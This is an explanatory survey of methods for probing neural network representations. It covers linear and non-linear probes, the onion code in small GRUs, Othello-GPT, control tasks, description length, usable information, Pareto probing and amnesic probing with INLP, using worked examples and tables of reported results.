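The last column leaves out constant factors and the effect of ε, so it shows only how the formulas compare. With both kinds of reader, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but the readers differ in how many features can be active at once. Doubling k roughly doubles the first figure but quadruples the last. The lower bound also applies to features that are simply on or off, so adding a constant and a ReLU to the linear reader would not help much.

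A linear probe can therefore fail even when features are stored linearly. The features may be present as directions, but with too much interference for any weighted sum to separate them. Such features are still less explicit than those a weighted sum can read, because the network needs extra computation to recover them.

### Single neurons

In the simplest form of storage, one neuron carries the content, so a reader needs to look at only one number. Neuroscientists call this local coding, as opposed to distributed coding, which spreads content over many neurons.

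A common view is that individual neurons in artificial networks mix unrelated concepts. Klindt and colleagues review evidence from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that some language programs use to represent words. People see several words that score highly on one of the numbers, plus one that doesn't belong, and have to find the odd one out. In one study, people were right 57% of the time with the original numbers and 71% of the time after researchers rewrote each embedding as a combination of a few learned directions.

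Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, measure how many neurons a reader has to look at together. They divide the mutual information between a layer and a label into pieces, and find the smallest group of neurons that reveals each piece. Some pieces are available from any of several neurons, while others appear only when a reader combines two or more. The representational complexity C is the average size of these smallest groups, weighted by the amount of information in each piece:

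C = (the sum, over all pieces, of bits in the piece × neurons needed) / total bits

If C = 1, single neurons reveal everything. The maximum is the number of neurons in the layer.

| Code | C |
|---|---|
| Four labels, with one neuron for each | 1 |
| Four labels in binary, with two copies of each digit | 1.21 |
| Sixteen labels in binary, in four neurons | 1.67 |
| Exclusive-or of two neurons | 1.89 |
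| Whether an odd number of three neurons are on | 2.83 |

For exclusive-or, C is slightly below the 2 one might expect, given that neither neuron alone provides any information about the output. The difference comes from how the method defines shared information. Identifying one of the sixteen labels takes all four neurons, but C is only 1.67 because smaller groups of neurons already provide partial information about the label.

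Ehrlich and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits. They limited each neuron to four or eight values so that the information would be finite and measurable. C fell during training and from layer to layer. In a network for classifying small photographs, C ended close to 1. These findings agree with the linear-probe results for image classifiers, although the two methods measure different things.

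C allows the reader to apply any rule to a neuron's value, however complicated. Suppose a neuron has eight levels and the label depends on whether the level is odd or even. C is then 1, but a linear probe fails because the label alternates as the level rises.

The main practical problem is that the number of possible kinds of piece grows quickly with the number of neurons, from 7,579 for five neurons to more than 7.8 million for six. Full calculations are therefore practical only for up to five neurons. For larger layers, Ehrlich and colleagues combine neurons into groups. With groups of two, the true value lies between the calculated value and twice that value, which is a wide range for a measure whose lowest value is 1.

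### Directions, subspaces and circles

Content stored along a direction involves many neurons, but one weighted sum of their activations is enough to read it. In an example from Klindt and colleagues, subtracting the activation for a picture of a ball from the activation for a picture of a pink ball leaves approximately the direction for "pink". Adding that direction to the activation for an elephant gives something close to the activation for a pink elephant.

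Some content takes several numbers to represent, so it occupies a subspace, a set of directions that must be considered together. For example, a network that remembers a sequence could reserve one subspace for the first word and another for the second. Content can also form a shape within its subspace. Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models have features that do not break down into independent one-dimensional ones, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle.

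To see how a circle works, number the days from 0 to 6 and place day n at

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

If a network places the days of the week evenly around a circle, moving forward three days is a rotation by three-sevenths of a full turn, and the day after Sunday is Monday. A single direction can't represent this, because it would put the days in a line with Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. A linear probe can still identify the day perfectly, because it computes a separate weighted sum for each day, and the sum for Tuesday is highest at Tuesday's point. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the days lie along a line or around a circle.

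### An "onion" code

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that is much further from linear. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one item at a time and hold all their memory of it in a single list of numbers. Each network read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them. The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences without error, and the larger ones repeated all of them correctly.

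The researchers first expected each position to have its own subspace. When that failed for small networks, they tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. They tested both ideas by replacing a symbol where it was supposedly stored and checking whether the network then repeated the new symbol instead of the old one.

| Numbers in memory | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion code |
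|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the onion code, a symbol has the same direction wherever it appears in the sequence, and its position determines the size of its contribution. Decimal numbers work similarly, so the sequence 2, 1, 7 can be written as 2 + 0.1 + 0.07 = 2.17. Rounding down gives the first digit, 2. Subtracting 2 and multiplying by ten gives 1.7, which rounds down to the second digit, 1, and the same steps then give the third. No linear function of the number can find the second digit, because that digit runs from 0 to 9 and returns to 0 each time the first digit increases.

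The small GRUs do much the same with 30 directions. The first symbol makes the largest contribution, so the network can output it immediately. That output becomes the next input, which lets the network subtract the symbol from its memory and expose the following one. This saves space, because a separate direction for every symbol in every position would require nearly 300 directions in a memory of 64 numbers.

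Linear probes couldn't decode this memory, and neither could MLP probes predicting all the symbols at once. A recurrent probe also failed unless it received its own previous predictions as input. A probe designed around the onion code recovered the sequence with 98% accuracy. A flexible probe can thus miss content that a specialised one can decode. In this code, how explicit a symbol is also depends on its position, because a decoder can find the first symbol directly but has to remove eight others to reach the ninth.

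The onion code is a clear counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but how much it matters for language models is less certain. Csordás and colleagues studied only small GRUs on one task, not transformers. The code also suits only memories that the network reads in a fixed order. Their onion method also worked on large networks that had a subspace for each position, so its success alone does not show which of the two codes a network uses. The evidence is stronger for the smallest networks because the linear alternatives failed there.

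### Othello-GPT

A network can also store content linearly while every linear probe for a closely related property fails. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only the sequence of moves in each game, not the board or the rules.

Researchers trained linear and non-linear probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. Only the non-linear probes succeeded. When the researchers changed the board state that these probes had found, the network's predicted moves changed too. The network seemed to use a model of the board that it did not store linearly.

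Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then found that linear probes worked with different labels. These probes predicted whether a square was empty, held a disc belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or held an opponent's disc ("theirs").

The relation between the two sets of labels explains both results. For an occupied square, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then m = c × t is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs".

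| Disc | Player to move | c | t | m = c × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (mine) |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (theirs) |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (theirs) |
| White | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (mine) |

Suppose a linear probe can recover m and t from the activation. The colour is their product, c = m × t, which is exclusive-or with +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe trained on them does no better than chance at telling black from white, although it can still recognise empty squares. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. A linear probe trained only on Black's turns would also succeed, because t is then always +1 and so c equals m, but it would get every colour backwards on White's turns.

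"Mine" and "theirs" are also more useful labels than "black" and "white" for predicting legal moves. A legal move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Stated this way, the rule is the same for both players. A network that tracked black and white would need two versions of the rule, or would have to convert the colours to "mine" and "theirs" first.

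The failed probes therefore showed correctly that the network did not encode black and white in a form that a linear probe could read. The mistake was to conclude that it had no linear representation of the board. Before drawing such a conclusion, researchers need to consider which variables would be convenient for the network's task, which may differ from the ones people use.

This also makes the strong linear representation hypothesis difficult to refute. When linear probes fail, a supporter can suggest that the right variable has not been found yet. A specific non-linear code that explains the network's behaviour, as in the small GRUs, is much better evidence against the hypothesis than failed probes are.

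### Multiplication in its own order

How we describe a network can also affect when it seems to have learned something. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, studied this in small transformers that learned to multiply modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing the product by that prime. Such networks often memorise their training examples quickly but begin to answer new ones correctly only thousands of steps later, which is known as grokking.

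Multiplication modulo 7 looks much simpler if the numbers are ordered as successive powers of 3, which are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Because 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers then means adding their exponents, which are known as discrete logarithms. A regular wave across the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 would look irregular across 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

For each hidden neuron, Sivasankar calculated the average activation for each possible answer, then broke this profile into waves of different frequencies. The measure was a score of how many neurons had the same strongest frequency. Sivasankar applied it to the same average activations with the answers in discrete-logarithm order, ordinary numerical order and random orders.

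In all 60 networks, across three primes, the score reached a fixed threshold first in discrete-logarithm order. Untrained networks already scored higher in this order, so Sivasankar also tested when the score had risen by an equal amount above its untrained level. Discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each prime. For the prime 97, the score in discrete-logarithm order crossed the fixed threshold an average of 1,745 steps before grokking. In numerical order, it crossed an average of 789 steps after grokking in the 19 networks where it crossed at all. A researcher using numerical order would often have concluded that this organisation appeared only after the network could generalise.

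Sivasankar's measure differs from a linear probe in that its result depends on how the researcher arranges the answers. Rotating an activation's coordinates does not change a linear probe's best accuracy, because the probe can adjust its weights to compensate. Both methods depend on describing the task in terms that fit the network's solution.

The study does not show that the early signal causes grokking, and Sivasankar withdrew the causal and predictive claims in an earlier version. Across all the tasks, every network that grokked had first memorised its training examples, so a signal's appearance before grokking is weak evidence that it detects the general solution. The time the score crossed the threshold was also only weakly related to when a network grokked.

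Sivasankar made similar comparisons on six other tasks, each based on a different mathematical group. For the task based on the symmetries of a 16-sided polygon, the advantage of the task's own description disappeared once the test required an equal rise. About half the strength of those networks' profiles was in simple patterns that the measure leaves out.

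## Separating what the network encodes from what the probe learns

A probe learns from labelled examples, so there are two possible reasons for a high score. The activation may present the property in a form that is easy to read, or the probe may have learned to compute the property itself. In the exclusive-or example, a probe with a hidden layer scores 100% on the two bits alone, although no earlier step has compared them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples could learn any task from it. (Swapping experiments run into the same problem when they use flexible mappings.)

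Researchers have tried four main remedies. They compare the probe with one trained on meaningless labels, measure how much the probe had to learn, fix the set of allowed probes in advance, or measure only what the activation adds to a simpler baseline.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's main experiment used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective". A probe can do well at this without information about grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to tag the embedding of "walk" as "verb", whatever role the word plays in the sentence.

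A control task measures how well the probe can memorise in this way:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Relabel the text so that each word has its random tag wherever it occurs.
3. Train a second probe of the same design on the random tags, and test it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on real tags.

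The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

The network cannot have learned the random tags, because the researchers made them up after it was trained. To get them right, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Memorisation also works on held-out sentences, since most of their words also occur in the probe's training sentences.

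Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with an embedding layer and two further layers that take context into account. These are their results for the first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
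| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags and learned the random ones almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags but made the random ones much harder to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

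Another control is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe on its activations predicted the real tags with 96.3% accuracy. A probe on ELMo's second contextual layer reached 96.6%, so by accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the untrained network's activations, so probes on them can rely more on memorised tags.

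This explanation also shows a weakness of selectivity: accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests indicated that it was the most selective. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is powerful or that the activations identify words clearly. In the thesis *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (2024), Hewitt calls the control-task baseline "in retrospect" a "bit of a kludge", but still defends the finding that simple probes are much less prone to such errors than complex ones.

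### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much a probe has to learn to reach its accuracy. In its setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender must send for the receiver to know every label.

If the sender and receiver have the same trained probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for that label. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about an eighth of a bit when p is 0.92, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes take many bits. But the receiver does not start with a trained probe, and sending the probe's weights would also take bits.

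The online code avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the probe's design, training procedure and random seed, and then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both train a probe on these labels. They get identical probes because they follow the same procedure.
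3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block of labels.
4. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until the receiver has every label.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − the sum, over all later labels, of log₂ p(label | activation)

where p always comes from a probe that has seen only earlier blocks. For example, suppose there are 16 labels, each "noun" or "verb", and two kinds of activation, A and B. The table shows the probability that the probe gives to each correct label, and the cost of each block, rounded to the nearest bit.

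| Labels sent | Examples the probe has seen | A: probability | A: bits | B: probability | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 | | 9 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 16 bits. The probes for A and B end up equally good, but the labels take 5 bits with A and 9 with B, because the pattern in A is clear from fewer examples. Voita and Titov also split this length into two parts. If a probe trained on all 16 examples gives each correct label a probability of 0.92, the labels would take 2 bits for a receiver who already had that probe. The remaining bits, 3 for A and 7 for B, come from having to learn the probe.

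In their main experiment, Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks on 950,028 words. Treating all 45 tags as equally likely would take more than 5,000 kilobits. The online code gave these lengths:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
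| Second contextual | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took about 75% more bits to send. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer, the random tags had higher accuracy with eight of them but never had a shorter description length. Description length also ranked the layers consistently across random seeds, whereas the first contextual layer sometimes had higher accuracy than the second and sometimes lower.

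They also tried a variational code, which does count the bits needed to send the weights. It treats each weight as a probability distribution and uses more bits the further that distribution is from a prior that the sender and receiver have agreed on. Weights that can be imprecise therefore need fewer bits. The results closely matched those of the online code, with 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones at the embedding layer. Training with this code also removes units that the probe does not need. For the first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 with the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 with the random ones.

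The difference between trained and untrained networks was also clearer in kilobits than in accuracy. When the task was to name a phrase's type, such as noun phrase, probes scored 86.4% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 77.6% when random matrices replaced the trained weights above the embeddings. Encoding the labels took 1,149 kilobits with the embeddings alone. The trained layer reduced this by 579 kilobits, and the untrained layer by only 68.

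### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the predictors used to extract it. A researcher chooses a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. The family must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so that access to an activation can never make the best prediction worse.

H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any predictor in V can achieve, or approach, when it sees the activation R. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors see nothing. The usable information, also called V-information, is

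I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families the answer can be very different, as in the exclusive-or example. Let V be logistic regression, which gives the answer 1 a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

Without the activation, the best prediction is one half, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. With the two bits as input, setting w1, w2 and b to zero also predicts one half every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to w1 is proportional to the sum of (p − correct answer) over the cases where x1 = 1. These are (1, 0), which contributes ½ − 1, and (1, 1), which contributes ½ − 0, so the slope is zero. The same is true for w2 and b. Because the loss is convex, a point with zero slope in every direction is a global minimum. H_V(Y | R) is therefore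 1 bit, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

Now add the product x1 × x2 to the activation. Logistic regression can then use

s = a(x1 + x2 − 2(x1 × x2) − ½)

which gives the correct answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−a/2)) in all four cases. With a = 2, this is 0.73, at a cost of 0.45 bits. With a = 10, it is 0.993, at a cost of 0.01 bits. As a grows, the cost gets as close to zero as we like, so H_V(Y | R) is 0 and the usable information is 1 bit.

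| Family of predictors | The two bits | The two bits and their product |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Probes with a small hidden layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Logistic regression | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Computing the product creates a bit of usable information for logistic regression. Computation cannot increase mutual information in this way, because of the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues regard the increase as an advantage of measuring usable information, because it explains how a network's layers can be useful without adding mutual information.

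Calling a reader "linear" does not fully describe it, because small details of the family can change how much information it extracts. A straight line can classify three of the four exclusive-or cases correctly, yet logistic regression extracts nothing. A different reader that applied the same line and then reported how often each of its answers was right would extract 0.31 bits, because its answer 0 would always be right and its answer 1 would be right two times out of three.

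Usable information can also depend on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. For example, some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so a reader with limited computing power can predict the output from the input but not the input from the output.

Researchers train a predictor on some examples and estimate the entropies from others. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error. The limit shrinks with more data and is smaller for simpler families of predictors. Estimates can fall slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero, so *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) treats anything under 0.01 bits as zero. The paper uses the measure to find shortcuts in datasets, and a probe could use the same sort of shortcut. In one dataset, a language model had to judge whether one sentence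 follows from another. The full sentences gave it 0.969 bits of usable information, and the words they shared gave it 0.289 bits on their own.

According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), the main strength of usable information is that it puts many kinds of comparison on a common scale, in bits. It can also be measured for a single example, where it is negative if the predictor would have done better by ignoring the input.

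Usable information depends only on the best predictor in the family, no matter how many examples are needed to find that predictor, whereas description length increases with the number of examples needed.

### Conditional probing

Researchers often compare activations with a baseline such as word embeddings by probing each separately and subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score. This can underestimate what the activations add. For example, an activation might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe would do worse on this activation than on the embeddings. The difference would be negative, even though the activation encodes the information that the embeddings lack.

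Hewitt and colleagues propose conditional probing, which gives the baseline B to both probes:

gain = score on [B; R] − score on [B; 0]

The brackets mean the two lists of numbers are joined end to end, and the zeros replace the missing activation R. If the score is the average log₂ p(correct label), the gain estimates H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R), the usable information that R adds to B.

They used this method to revisit ELMo's two contextual layers, with the embedding layer as the baseline. For a set of 17 parts of speech, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the difference between the layers. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its embeddings, simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that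 the information that fades is mostly information the embeddings already supply, while information the embeddings don't supply remains usable much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the trends for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

The activation alone may not contain the information measured by the conditional gain. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, x1 and x2, where x1 is the baseline and x2 is the activation. With a probe that has a hidden layer, the conditional gain is a full bit, although x2 alone gives no information about the label.

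### Powerful probes or simple ones?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction these remedies try to draw. They argue that, in terms of information, learning the task from an activation is the same as finding that the activation encodes it, so they see no reason to restrict the probe. They also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of how people learn words. They add that a control task bears little resemblance to natural language, since its best solution is a lookup table that stores each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words.

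The two sides interpreted the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's 1,000-unit probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. Their linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe was combining separate clues for "plural" and "name" into a category that ELMo did not represent. Pimentel and colleagues replied that more accurate probes make fewer errors overall, so they are less likely to mislead.

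The argument for powerful probes is sound if the goal is to measure mutual information. But the same researchers showed that, by this measure, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing for probing to measure. They treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property, and restricting the family makes the hypothesis testable. Hewitt compares a network to a library, where the knowledge is present but readers must decide how hard they are willing to work to find it. On this view, a network accomplishes something when it makes a property available to weaker probes. Any measure of explicitness therefore needs some limit on the probe.

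Preferring the weakest probe also fails, as *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed. The paper included a one-hot representation, which has one position for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the current word and 0 everywhere else. This contains only the word's identity, but very simple probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from it than from the other representations. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText representations beat BERT at every level of complexity when complexity was measured by the size of a linear probe's weights. The task was partly responsible, because looking up each word's tag in the training data was already 86% accurate in English.

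"Pareto Probing" proposes training many probes of different complexity and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it summarises how good the representation is across the whole range of complexity. One measure of complexity the paper uses is how well a probe can memorise training examples with shuffled labels.

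Pimentel and colleagues also recommend harder tasks, such as working out the full grammatical structure of a sentence. On that task, the area under the curve for English was 0.57 with BERT, 0.40 with fastText, 0.39 with random vectors and 0.32 with one-hot representations. BERT also had the largest area in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi, at 0.27 to 0.25. They advise publishing the curves along with the areas, because a single number hides the trade-off.

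No measure of complexity is neutral. Limiting a linear probe's rank restricts which functions it can compute, while penalising large weights only discourages some solutions. Description length also depends on the researcher's choices. With the variational code, a researcher can choose a prior that gives a favoured kind of probe a shorter description. The online code needs no explicit prior over weights, but its result still depends on the probe's design and training procedure.

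### How much data the probe gets

Results can also depend on the number of training examples. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. Ordinary probing measures one point on this curve. Description length is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset, and mutual information corresponds to the loss with unlimited data. If the curves of two representations cross, either one can score better, depending on the measure and the size of the dataset.

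In a simple example, the label is the exclusive-or of certain bits in a long input, and the probe isn't told which ones. One representation is the raw input, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong, say, 10% of the time. The noisy copy gives 90% accuracy straight away but can never do better. With the raw input, a suitable learner can only guess at first, but it can learn the rule exactly once it has enough examples. The noisy copy therefore scores higher on a small dataset, but the raw input overtakes it when there is enough data.

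The same thing happened with ELMo. These are the description lengths for part-of-speech tags, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Training examples | Embedding | First contextual layer | Second contextual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

The embedding layer appears to make parts of speech most explicit with 461 examples but least explicit with the full dataset. In an experiment on handwritten digits, one representation scored best on both loss and description length with 60 examples, and a different one did with 31,936.

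Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε and measuring what it takes to reach it. They define two measures, where L(n) is the expected loss after n examples:

- **ε sample complexity:** the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε.
- **Surplus description length:** the sum, over all n, of L(n) − ε, counting only the terms above zero.

In the 16-label example above, suppose ε is a quarter of a bit. The probe on A reaches this target after four examples and the probe on B after eight. The surplus is 2 bits for A and 6 bits for B. If the loss never rises above the target again, adding more data will not change either surplus, whereas the ordinary description length keeps growing as long as the probe makes any errors.

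To reach a target of 0.1 nats, a probe on ELMo's first contextual layer needed 237,967 examples, and a probe on the second needed the full 474,838. A probe on the embedding layer did not reach the target even with the full dataset, so its result was only a lower limit, "more than 474,838". With 461 examples, no probe reached the target, so when the dataset is small, these measures give no ranking rather than a wrong one.

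The result still depends on the target. A copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the target allows more uncertainty than that, the noisy copy ranks higher because it needs so few examples, but if the target allows less, only the raw input can meet it. The remedy therefore removes the dependence on dataset size, but researchers must still decide how good a prediction has to be before the content counts as readable.

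### Controls in 2026

Control tasks remain in use despite these objections. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a baseline for interpreting probe accuracy and warn that a probe with low selectivity may be using irrelevant features.

Newer studies design the control around the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching an activation into another run of the model will lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore has two controls. One gives all activations from the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real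 labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other connection between activations and labels.

All 50 probes had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The average difference was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B. Position alone therefore cannot explain the results.

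A control can also introduce errors. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to use probes to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe might distinguish the suspect questions from a reference set only because the two differ in topic or style. Braun therefore estimated how much of the probe's accuracy came from these surface differences, subtracted it, and compared the result with the accuracy of probes on shuffled labels.

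One result looked significant, with p = 0.0075. But the estimate that Braun subtracted varied across random splits of the data, and this variation was 1.30 to 1.56 times as large as the variation in the results with shuffled labels. Including this uncertainty raised p to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion about contamination. Selectivity and conditional gains are also differences between two estimates, so their uncertainty should include the errors in both.

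In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid giving the probe any access to correct answers. They train the language model itself by reinforcement learning, but reward its answers at random. They prove that these rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from something else, such as abilities the model already has.

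One experiment used two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more specialised data. Both were trained on identical answers to arithmetic problems, with identical random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, its accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points, while the later version's rose by 4.5. When the later version had written them, the average gains were 2.9 points for the earlier version and 13.7 for the later one. The two versions therefore responded differently to training even when they saw the same answers.

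The results varied a lot between runs. In its best run, the later version improved from 13.5% to 80%, but identifying the best run requires knowing the correct answers, so the averages are better evidence. Mao and colleagues also change the model's weights, whereas an ordinary probe leaves them frozen. Their method therefore measures what a model can readily learn to do, which may include abilities that its current activations don't make explicit.

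## Removing content to see whether the network uses it

A probe may decode content that has no effect on the network's output. The content may be left over from earlier processing, or it may only correlate with something the network does use. For example, a word's position in a sentence partly predicts its grammatical role, so a probe may decode the role from activations that only track position. In a removal experiment, a researcher tests for use more directly by deleting the content and checking whether the network behaves differently.

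### Deleting what a probe reads

Suppose a language model has to choose between "is" and "are", and a linear probe can tell from its activations whether the subject is singular or plural. The test has four steps:

1. Take the direction u that the probe reads, which is the difference between its weights for the two labels, scaled to length 1.
2. Subtract the part of each activation h that lies along u, which gives h′ = h − (u·h)u.
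3. Run the later layers on h′ and measure how much the model's choices change.
4. Repeat with a random direction in place of u, and compare.

For example, if h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then u·h = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose product with u is zero. Once this is done to every activation, the product is always zero, so the probe can no longer tell singular from plural. If a probe reads several directions, the researcher removes all of them and compares the result with removing the same number of random directions, because deleting any part of an activation can harm the network's performance.

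Deleting the directions one probe uses is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property along another direction. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore used an existing algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a probe, deletes the directions it uses, trains another on what is left, and repeats until the probes do no better than guessing the most common label.

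They applied it to the last activations before BERT predicts a word. In their first experiment, BERT saw the whole sentence and had to output the word at each position, which it did with 94% accuracy. These are the results for six properties:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
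| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 points for removing random directions. Removing information about phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although probes decoded them far better than the 59% expected from guessing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random removal did.

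The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence. INLP deleted 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random dimensions reduced accuracy nearly as much. When words were hidden, accuracy fell to 4.7% in both cases.

As a further check, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other content.

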